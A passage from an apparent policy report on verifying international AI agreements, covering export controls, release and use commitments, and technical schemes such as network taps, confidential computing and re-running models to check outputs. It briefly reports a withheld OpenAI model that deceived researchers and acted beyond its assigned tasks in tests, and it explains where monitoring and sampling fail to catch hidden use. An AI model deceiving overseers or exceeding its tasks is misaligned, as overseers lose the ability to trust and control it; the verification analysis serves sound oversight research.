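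A copy made this way is incomplete. The weaker model has to be fairly capable already, and a million answers may teach it only one of the stronger model's skills, though that may be all the copier wants. It is also difficult to prove that copying took place. The copy may share its source's turns of phrase or even give the source's name as its own, but a model trained on ordinary web pages can do the same, because the web is full of text that other models wrote. The best evidence is in the account records of the company running the service, which a rival government normally cannot access.

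### China's draft export controls

A government knows more about releases from its own territory than any outsider does, at least if companies must report them. On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. The announcement, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026"), also introduced a temporary register. Until the new list takes effect, a company must register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control along with the technology. It must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the deal's value.

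These entries cover selected customers and transfers to allies, where outside monitoring is weakest. But they depend on companies reporting honestly, and they would not include stolen copies. The draft also leaves a large gap for distillation. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes access through application programming interfaces, the connections by which customers' software sends questions to a model. A foreign company could collect a million answers from a restricted model in China to train its own model, without creating an entry in the register.

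Only the Chinese authorities could check some of the proposed rules. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Foreign testers might get a model to repeat a secret document, but if they failed, they would need the training records to conclude that its training data contained no secret documents.

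Beijing plans to keep allowing the release of open-weight models. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that companies publishing AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licenses, issued almost as soon as they apply, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The spokesperson also listed AI-assisted searching for software flaws among the technologies to be restricted. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, would presumably be exempt because its weights are already public, even though it scored 76% on CyberGym-E2E, three points behind Large 4.

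The register is a domestic tool. If China accepted a release limit, Beijing could use the register to catch companies that broke the rules. Other governments would benefit only if Beijing showed them the entries, which the announcement does not provide for. Even then, they would have to trust that the Chinese government had recorded its own transfers.

### Seeing a breach and stopping it

Quick detection helps most when the other side can still do something about the breach. With open weights, it usually can't do much, since every downloaded copy of Large 4 would keep working even if Mistral deleted the original. The license requires companies that sell the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Mistral, but a foreign military running the model in a closed network could ignore the license with little risk. Closing a public service is more effective because customers lose access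 at once, although they keep the answers they have saved.

By contrast, a state can end a breach of a use commitment by switching the system off or giving the decision back to an officer, although the breach may go on for years without anyone outside noticing. Ending it doesn't undo the harm already done, and if the breach was an attack, the attack may already be over.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can offset the advantage of quick detection. Suppose that two breaches each do one unit of harm per month. In the first, a state publishes dangerous weights. Everyone knows on the first day, but the harm continues for the 36 months it takes defenses to catch up, and totals 36 units. In the second, a state secretly uses AI for a prohibited task, and its rival has a 10% chance each month of finding out and forcing it to stop. On average, this breach lasts ten months and does ten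 units of harm. It would do more harm than the first only if the monthly chance of discovery were below 1 in 36, or about 3%. For some use commitments the chance may well be lower, and exposure may not force a powerful state to stop.

A release limit therefore works mainly by deterrence or by giving other states time to object before publication. Mistral announced its release date three weeks ahead, and a treaty could require every developer to do the same and to submit the final version for testing. China's automatic licenses would give the government notice of a release but almost no time to examine it.

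Outsiders can also check fairly well whether a developer has withheld a model. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. Anyone could check that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among OpenAI's public services. Private access for a few customers would have been harder to rule out.

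The decision concerned release, but the model had been expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which would also make it useful inside OpenAI. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's staff were still using it for programming or research. They would have the same trouble checking Anthropic's November 2026 promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

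## Checking a use commitment from outside

A promise about how people use a model is hard to check from outside, mainly because running a finished model takes little equipment. The calculations for training assumed hundreds of thousands of chips, but a prohibited use may need only eight.

### What one server can do

A model with a trillion weights, about the size of Mistral Large 4, takes up 1,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte per weight. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have 1,128 gigabytes in total, so the model fits on a single server with some room left for the text it is processing. At full load the server draws about 10 kW, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

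Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose that this one uses 40 billion, and that a ministry has it read and write 50 million tokens a day:

- computation: 2 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per day
- average rate: 4 × 10¹⁸ / 86,400 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second
- peak rate of the server: 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second
- share of the peak rate: about 0.6%

Servers never reach their peak rate while generating text, because they spend most of their time fetching weights from memory. But 50 million tokens a day is only about 580 per second, which one server should be able to generate if it processes many requests at once.

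With 50 million tokens a day, a ministry could search 5 million lines of a rival's software for flaws daily, at ten tokens per line. Or it could use 50,000 tokens to analyze each of 1,000 possible targets, the number US forces struck in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

The training run in the earlier example needed 400 MW, as much power as 40,000 of these servers. Even the smallest site for which the Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images uses 50 MW, enough to power 5,000 of them. Analysts would see no construction to warn them either, because the ministry can use a server it bought years ago.

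### Reading the messages of a billion people

Some prohibited uses are much larger. Suppose that a state has promised not to use AI for mass surveillance, and then has the same model process 2,000 tokens a day (about 1,500 words) on each of a billion people. If the chips run at 30% of their peak rate, the program needs:

- tokens: 10⁹ × 2,000 = 2 × 10¹² per day
- computation: 8 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP per day
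- average rate: about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second
- chips: about 6,000
- power, at 1.4 kW per chip: about 9 MW

This estimate depends on how efficiently the chips run, but even at 10% of their peak rate the program would need only about 26 MW. A site of either size is too small for analysts to find reliably in satellite images.

The state would probably not build a separate site. The surveillance program would take up only about half a percent of Colossus 2, far less than the normal difference in load between a busy afternoon and a quiet night at a site that serves customers. The confidence interval in Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site is 17 times the size of the program.

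If the model reasoned at length about each person and used ten times as many tokens, the state would need about 60,000 chips and 90 MW. Analysts could find a site of that size, but they still wouldn't know what its chips were doing.

An upper limit on a state's computing power can rule out a prohibited training run, but it helps very little in verifying a commitment on use. It could show that a state with only 1,000 AI chips is not using them to read a billion people's messages. But most governments that worry their rivals have more chips than that, and almost any government can afford a single server, which can be enough for some prohibited uses.

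### Four reasons why use is harder to govern than development

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulating the deployment of AI models is generally harder than regulating their development. It gives four reasons, some stronger than others.

People use models in many ways, in many places and on many kinds of equipment. This makes commitments on the use of an open-weight model such as Large 4 nearly impossible to verify, since nobody can list the computers that hold a copy. The problem is much smaller for a model whose weights have never left its developer's servers, because an inspector with access to those servers could examine all of its use. Harack and colleagues similarly propose to narrow the search by strictly controlling either the copies of a model or the hardware that runs it. They acknowledge that neither method would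 prove anything about computers outside the scheme.

Checks on use also tend to expose more private or secret information. Developers guard their weights and training code closely, but inspectors can detect a training run with a power meter, or block one with slow cables, without reading any code. To find out what an army is asking a model to do, they would have to read its queries. Checking a simpler rule, such as one that only approved models may run, would expose much less. Harack and colleagues suggest that an operator might only need to declare which model runs on which machines. The risk of exposure therefore applies mainly to rules about purpose, which most use commitments contain.

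A small amount of use can be enough to do serious harm, for example to design a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Harack and colleagues conclude that someone would have to examine a large proportion of all use closely. Whether that is so depends on how many exchanges with the model a breach takes. If inspectors read a random share *f* of all exchanges and recognize every prohibited one they read, they detect a breach of *n* exchanges with a probability of 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a sample of 1%, that gives:

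- 1 exchange: 1%
- 100 exchanges: 63%
- 1,000 exchanges: more than 99.9%

Inspectors would have to read about 45% of all exchanges to have a 95% chance of catching a breach that takes five exchanges. Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch a single dangerous answer, but it could expose a surveillance program or routine targeting, where even a small sample would contain many violations. This assumes that inspectors can sample exchanges from every relevant machine. An outside observer can't read any of the exchanges.

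The remaining problem is speed. Most methods of proving that a particular model produced a particular output take many times longer than producing it. Sampling helps with this too. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the exchange itself, proving every exchange would take about 1,000 times the hardware. Proving one in every thousand would only double the computation, and inspectors would still have a 63% chance of catching a breach that spanned 1,000 exchanges. Better methods could also reduce the computation needed, and research continues. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a project titled "Progress on provable inference for large language models". Of the reasons use commitments are harder to verify, this one will probably weaken soonest. But even an instant proof would establish only which model produced an answer, and an inspector would still have to find out what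 the answer was for.

### Which agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues also estimate which kinds of agreements states could verify if they started now, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
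| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect computational emergencies and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The biggest change, from "no" to "yes", is for rules about computations in data centers, which include inference as well as training. This is more optimistic about use commitments than the four reasons might suggest, but the improvement depends on cooperation. States would have to install verification hardware in their data centers and build a shared data center that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues consider outside monitoring "of limited use" for this purpose, because one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computations. They made their estimates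 in July 2025, so the five years would end in 2030 only if the work had begun at once.

The "yes" also applies only to declared computers, so a single server in a ministry basement could stay outside the scheme.

The "political limitations" in the first two rows also come from the difficulty of checking use. A state that sends chips abroad can confirm that they arrived, but it must be willing to risk the recipient misusing them.

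### Permitted and prohibited uses can look identical

Even an inspector who could read every question and answer would not always recognize a violation. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flaws in software. A security researcher who wants to repair the software and a criminal who wants to break into it may ask the same question and get the same answer, so whether the use is a violation depends on what the person does next.

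The problem is at least as serious in military work. A list of the buildings in a city that still have electricity can help a relief agency deliver medicine or an air force choose what to bomb. Summarizing a person's phone calls may be lawful if they are a foreign soldier and unlawful if they are a citizen at home.

The Pentagon's 2026 contract with OpenAI shows how much can depend on context. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, quotes part of the contract. The contract forbids the military to use OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". To apply that clause, someone reading the model's output would also have to know which weapon received it and which policy covered that weapon. An amendment provides that the system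 "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons, so the reader would also need to know what the user intended.

A training run above a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a violation whatever the developer wants the model for. Negotiators could also remove the question of purpose from a use commitment by banning an entire activity, such as AI searches for software flaws, but the ban would stop the searches that defenders need.

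### What a supplier can see

The organization that runs a model on its own computers can best see how people use it. It can store the questions and answers, link them to accounts, and cut off a customer. It has a limited view of what happens afterward, but it knows far more than anyone watching from abroad. The company that made the model can see this use only if it also runs the computers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the opposite arrangement in a dispute with the Pentagon. Its policies prohibit the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's involvement in sensitive operations and designated the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, Anthropic cannot see how it is used, has no technical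 ability to control it and has no "kill switch". An Associated Press report in Newsday specifies that the filing concerned classified military networks. According to AIChief, Anthropic executive Ramasamy said in a court declaration that a contractor runs the system without any outside connection, and that Anthropic then loses all access.

Anthropic had an interest in making these statements, because the government was arguing that the company might interfere with military operations, which it could not do without access. But the arrangement described is a normal way to protect a secret network, and other evidence from the war in Iran is consistent with it.

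On February 28, 2026, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon was choosing targets with help from a platform that ran Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike. In *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, Manson and Chang (2026) treated his answer as a sign of a wider knowledge gap among executives who sell AI to the military.

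Amodei nevertheless said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. His reason, as Amnesty International USA quoted it, was that "a human made that final call, not Claude". He may well be right, but someone who does not know whether the military used Claude in a strike cannot know how carefully an officer reviewed Claude's output before the strike. His statement seems to rest on how the military is supposed to make such decisions, and a foreign government could have reached the same conclusion by reading the Pentagon's published policy.

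Others had trouble getting answers too. The public learned from two unnamed sources that the military was using Claude against Iran, and George Washington University noted in March that the Pentagon had not clarified how. Four months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its investigation. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released it. A rival state has far less power over the Pentagon than senators who help set its budget.

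OpenAI's contract lets the supplier see more of how its models are used. OpenAI says the service is cloud-only, that it runs its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag suspicious requests), and that employees with security clearances help the government use the models. OpenAI expects this to let it "independently verify" that the military does not cross its red lines, which are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service under this agreement. This restriction is easier to check than a rule about purpose because a host normally knows which organizations have accounts.

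This description comes from OpenAI, which published it while defending a controversial deal. The classifiers can flag a request to plan a drone attack, but they can't show whether an officer considered the answer before acting on it. Cleared employees who notice a violation presumably aren't allowed to tell the public, let alone a foreign government. The arrangement might still deter the Pentagon from breaking the terms, but it gives Beijing nothing to examine.

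The contracts are not easy to obtain. The Intercept had to sue for the records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The other suppliers' terms now matter more than Anthropic's, because the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Two weeks later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

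Some senators want more information about the AI models the military uses. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from October that would direct the defense secretary to create new reporting requirements for commercial frontier models. Congress could learn more from such reports than it does now, but a rival could use them only if the government published them and the rival believed them.

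### Anthropic's three promises

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced three restrictions on Anthropic's own work: one on training, one on release and one on use. They make a useful comparison because the same company announced all three on the same day.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The main purpose was to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

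Someone with a power meter at the right data centers could probably detect a pretraining run. Outsiders have no such meter, and satellite images don't show what Anthropic's chips are doing, but they may get some evidence later. If Anthropic released a much larger model in February, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that pretraining began in January.

They may have to wait longer for that evidence, because Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Any customer can check this promise by looking at the list of available models, though the promise does not cover a model that Anthropic gives only to a few partners.

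The third restriction is a use commitment. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not apply it to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", in the wording that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes. To check this, an outsider would need to know:

- when the training ended, which the company need not announce
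- whether the model advanced the frontier, before anyone outside could test it
- which research the staff gave it during the 14 days
- what that research was aimed at

The last item is the hardest to check, even for someone inside the company. The commitment allows staff to use the new model for safety research during those two weeks, so evidence that the model was running would not show a breach. A program that makes safety experiments run faster may also speed up the training of the next model. A secret pretraining run would involve many people and a large share of the company's chips, but a single researcher could break this commitment by giving the model a prohibited task.

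Yet this promise may affect the pace of AI development more than the delay in training does. Lifland (2026) compared the two in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because other research continued, though Lifland thought this estimate somewhat too low. A 14-day wait postponed the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

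The comparison favors the wait because Lifland assumed that it would apply repeatedly as AI advanced, while the training delay happened once. The estimates are also highly uncertain, and Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. Amodei's proposed legislation would set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which in the same model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Such a law would have far more effect than the training delay, but regulators would have to verify how companies use models internally.

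Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators in the company, which he called "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic was giving them permanent access. By October, the company had agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law should require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators and give them roughly the access of an employee.

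Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. The objection about revocation is hard to answer as long as the arrangement is voluntary. But there is some evidence that METR is independent. In November it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and outsiders could hardly have established it themselves.

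With an employee's access, METR could look at records of what Anthropic's staff asked a new model to do during its first 14 days, and ask the staff why. But a Chinese official who wanted to know whether Anthropic had kept its promise would have to trust METR, an American nonprofit that works there at Anthropic's invitation.

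## Checking a use commitment inside data centers

Suppose a state does let its rival's inspectors attach equipment to its data centers. One of the most detailed public plans for that equipment is Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft from MIRI. Cankaya assumes that each government has some of the best hackers in the world and the help of all its companies, that the host wants to break the agreement in secret, and that the verifier wants to steal the host's models. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes.

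### One exchange, from question to verdict

An agreement might ban using AI to search for flaws in the software of the other side's power grid. Suppose an officer asks a model in one of the host's military data centers to summarize a report on spare parts. The verifier should be able to confirm that the ban allows this request without learning anything about spare parts.

Before the officer types anything, the two states agree on a list of approved models and a list of prohibited uses, and the host hands over a hash of each approved model. The host also keeps a log, which Cankaya calls a manifest, of what its computers did and when. The log is only the host's claim, and the rest of the system tests it.

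Inspectors then install network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. They need one on every link between a group of servers and the outside world, and for inference the group can be as small as a few hundred chips. The officer's question passes the tap on its way in and the summary on its way out, both mixed with file transfers and other people's messages. Without separating them, the tap cuts the stream into bundles and computes a hash of each one.

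Only the hashes go to the verifier, while the host keeps the text. Each hash is a cryptographic commitment, which means the verifier cannot reconstruct the report from it, but if the host later changed one letter of the text, the hash would no longer match. A splitter made of fused glass fibers gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends out, so the host can recompute the hashes and check that the tap sends nothing else.

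Keeping the text from a data center with 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens per second, would take about 7 petabytes of storage a day, assuming about 200 bytes of packaging around each token. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, a year of records would need about $50 million worth of disks, which is probably less than 1% of the price of the chips. Other traffic would add to this, and Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic in AI data centers as an open question.

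Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. The host committed to the hashes before it knew which ones the verifier would pick, so it can't prepare a clean set of records for the check.

If the officer's exchange is among them, the text goes into a sealed evaluation facility inside the host's own data center. The facility holds at least three small computer clusters from different suppliers, including one trusted by the host, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the text against the hash, reruns the approved model on the officer's question, and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It then screens the exchange for prohibited uses.

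The fast AI chips that repeat the calculation don't have to be trustworthy, because a much simpler computer sends them the input but not the recorded output. A rigged chip would not have the output it needs to fake a match.

A result leaves the facility only if all the clusters agree on it. For the officer's exchange, the result would be the hashes the verifier asked about and a "yes". A precedent from nuclear arms control is CIVET, a system designed to analyze radiation readings from a warhead and show inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

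The check can also end early. If the host cannot produce text that matches the hash, it fails the check. If the new answer differs from the old one, the log may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the clusters' results differ, nothing leaves the facility. The last two cases call for an investigation, but Cankaya does not say what that would involve.

Scher and Thiergart called a data center that both sides trust "a tall order", because the host must send its secrets there. Cankaya's plan addresses this by placing the facility on the host's site, so the secrets stay on site. But every monitored data center may then need its own sealed facility, and each one is another place where a secret could leak to the verifier.

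### Trusting the chip or watching the cable

Recent AI chips have a built-in alternative to network taps called confidential computing. The chip works in a protected mode that keeps the data encrypted and shuts out even the owner of the computer. It can also use a secret key that the manufacturer installed to sign a statement of which software and model it has loaded. A verifier who trusts the key can check the statement from anywhere.

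| | Confidential computing | Separate network devices |
|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The chip's designer, its factory and its secret keys | Simple optical parts, and guards who make sure that no other connection exists |
| Use with existing hardware | Only on chips that have the feature | Possible in principle with any AI chip |
| Cost | From about 1% to 40% of performance in published tests | No measured cost; the goal is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware |
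| State of development | On sale | Design and simulation |

Published tests disagree on how much confidential computing slows GPUs. On a single H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21% longer with a small model and 27% to 30% longer with a bigger one. On the newer Blackwell chips, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured a 13% to 27% drop in throughput. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured losses of 30% to 40% with standard software but only 1% to 3% with well-configured software. Nvidia also reports minimal losses on its B300 systems.

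Yin and Wang found that the arithmetic itself ran at 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. They traced most of the overall loss to the encrypted connection between the chip and the rest of the computer, so the results depend heavily on how well the software uses that connection. Vendors ran most of these tests and have a reason to want low figures. But two governments could decide to accept even a 30% loss.

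Trust is the bigger obstacle. All these tests used chips from Nvidia, an American company. Beijing would have to believe that Nvidia had not given Washington a way to forge the signed statements, and Washington would have to believe the same of Huawei. Opening up a few chips would not be enough to establish that trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique could rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary during design or manufacture.

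Their own device avoids the problem by not relying on a processor that both sides must trust. When it needs a random number, for example, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side can control the result. The host and the verifier each watch the device's output through their own glass splitter, which contains no software and is simple enough to inspect under a microscope.

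The device records only what enters and leaves the data center, so it reveals little about a calculation whose result stays inside, and it is useless if the data center has another connection to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues also expect that some information could leave unnoticed in small variations of a model's output, which they call the main weakness left to fix. They have not yet built the hardware. Their simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built related devices that run at full speed, so closing the gap is probably an engineering problem.

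In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think both approaches could be useful. They think that on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that insecure chips might have to be replaced. Taps suit chips states already own, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware close to the chip.

### Can a verifier repeat the calculation?

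The scheme depends on getting the same answer twice, which is hard because computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. AI chips change the order depending on how many requests they are handling at once. A tiny difference can change one token, which then changes the rest of the answer. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers.

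Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, designed a test that tolerates these differences. A model gives every possible next token *i* a score ℓᵢ. The software then adds random noise *gᵢ*, multiplied by a setting *T* (the "temperature") that controls how varied the answers are, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

If the host and the verifier start their random number generators from the same seed, they get the same noise. The verifier can then calculate which token should have been chosen and how far the recorded token's score falls below that token's score. The gap is zero when the two tokens match, which happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. The average gap over many tokens shows whether the host used the declared model and settings.

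The researchers tested this on three small models, with about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. In some set-ups they ran the model honestly but on different chips or software. In others they deliberately changed something, for instance by compressing the weights to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run but slightly worse. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test detected that compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The only extra work for the host is sharing the seed, and the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, often three to five times faster than the host wrote it.

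A second version of the test compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and it needed just two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression. The host has to compute and store the fingerprints, though in the easier cases they can take less than one byte per token.

The results were weaker when the two sides used different hardware. With the largest of the three models, the basic test could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest setup out of their main results for that model, because its deviations were as large as those caused by one of the deliberate changes. A treaty would therefore have to specify the permitted software closely so that honest hosts don't appear to be cheating.

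Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that the verifier need not tolerate any differences. In these experiments the rounding was almost always predictable, provided that the host recorded:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among chips
- the versions of all the software
- how many exchanges the chips processed together at each step

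Only the last item changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. For a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced every one of 71 million intermediate values in one part of the calculation. With exact re-running, rounding could no longer explain a mismatch, and the hidden variation that worried Cankaya and colleagues would largely disappear.

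The program covers a single small model, and the experiments used only Nvidia chips. One larger model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave different results on repeated runs because of how the software unpacked its compressed weights. A reader of the system overview objected that any update to a data center's software could prevent exact re-runs. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives repeatable results, and the reader conceded the point for inference but not for training.

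### What exists and what is still a proposal

| Part of the check | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On sale |
| Approximate re-running | Public software, tested on three small models |
| Exact re-running | Demonstrated for one small model |
| Ordinary network taps | In commercial use, for example at stock exchanges |
| Taps for two rival states | Design and simulation |
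| Sealed evaluation facility | Proposal |
| Software that judges the purpose of a use | Early demonstrations |

Two companies are trying to join some of these parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' test on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project on two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and the results will be published even if the system fails.

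Lucid's first tests check where the chips are, which model is loaded, and whether the work matches a declared list of jobs. The company calls its set-up "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and has no results yet. It also reports Amodo's assessment that, across the field, the security of re-running facilities and the safe installation of taps are both "not on track", and that attempts to break the re-running process have not started.

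Commercial AI services offer much less verification than a treaty would need. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing inference and finds that 15 use technology that a major provider already runs. For example, Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate steps, but only the provider can check the signature. None of the four providers examined issues a certificate that ties an answer to the question, the model weights and the hardware. The paper rates none of the 20 methods as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

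### How many exchanges to check

Suppose a state's declared data centers handle a billion exchanges a day and the verifier checks one in 1,000. By the earlier sampling formula, the chance of drawing at least one of *n* prohibited exchanges is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If the screening software detects a breach only half the time, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ.

| Prohibited exchanges | Chance of drawing at least one | Chance of also recognizing one |
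|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 92% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 99.3% |

Even mediocre software would therefore probably flag a program of 5,000 exchanges. But the last column assumes that the software's mistakes are independent from one record to the next. If it misses a breach because it can't recognize that kind of work, it may miss all 5,000, and a larger sample won't help.

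The amount of computation is manageable. Cankaya uses an average of 6,000 tokens per exchange and a model that applies 100 billion weights to each token. A million checks a day would then take 2 × 10¹¹ × 6,000 × 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which about 35 H100s could do at 40% of their peak speed. Imitating the chips would take about 8,500 ordinary processors if the imitation needs ten times as much computation as the plain arithmetic. Cankaya expects it to need at least that much.

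Verifiers could also check a fixed number of exchanges, regardless of the total. Cankaya correctly calculates that 3,200 checks, which take little effort, have a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports 0.1% of its records. But for a host that handles a billion exchanges a day, 0.1% is a million. If the host misreported only 5,000 of the billion, the same 3,200 checks would have just a 1.6% chance of catching it. A small fixed sample can therefore expose mass surveillance but would very likely miss a targeted search for software flaws.

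The same arithmetic applies to zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that would let the host prove that a certain model produced an answer without showing anyone the model or the text. This part of the check would then not need the sealed facility. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that a host with 200,000 chips could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's work was false. Cankaya assumes that such a host handles 17 billion requests a day, so almost 5 million of them could still be false.

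### A hundred false alarms a day

A million checks a day also produce false alarms. At a rate of one per 10,000 checks, there would be 100 a day. That strict rate comes from an earlier study of mismatched outputs that Cankaya and colleagues cite. At the 1% false-alarm rate used in the main tests of re-running, there would be 10,000 a day.

Suppose the host makes all 5,000 prohibited exchanges on the same day. The verifier samples about five of them and recognizes two or three. That day also produces 100 false alarms, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 2.4%. If the host spreads the exchanges over 100 days, the two or three real alarms are mixed with 10,000 false ones. The 92% in the table is the chance that at least one prohibited exchange sets off an alarm, but people may still dismiss that alarm as false.

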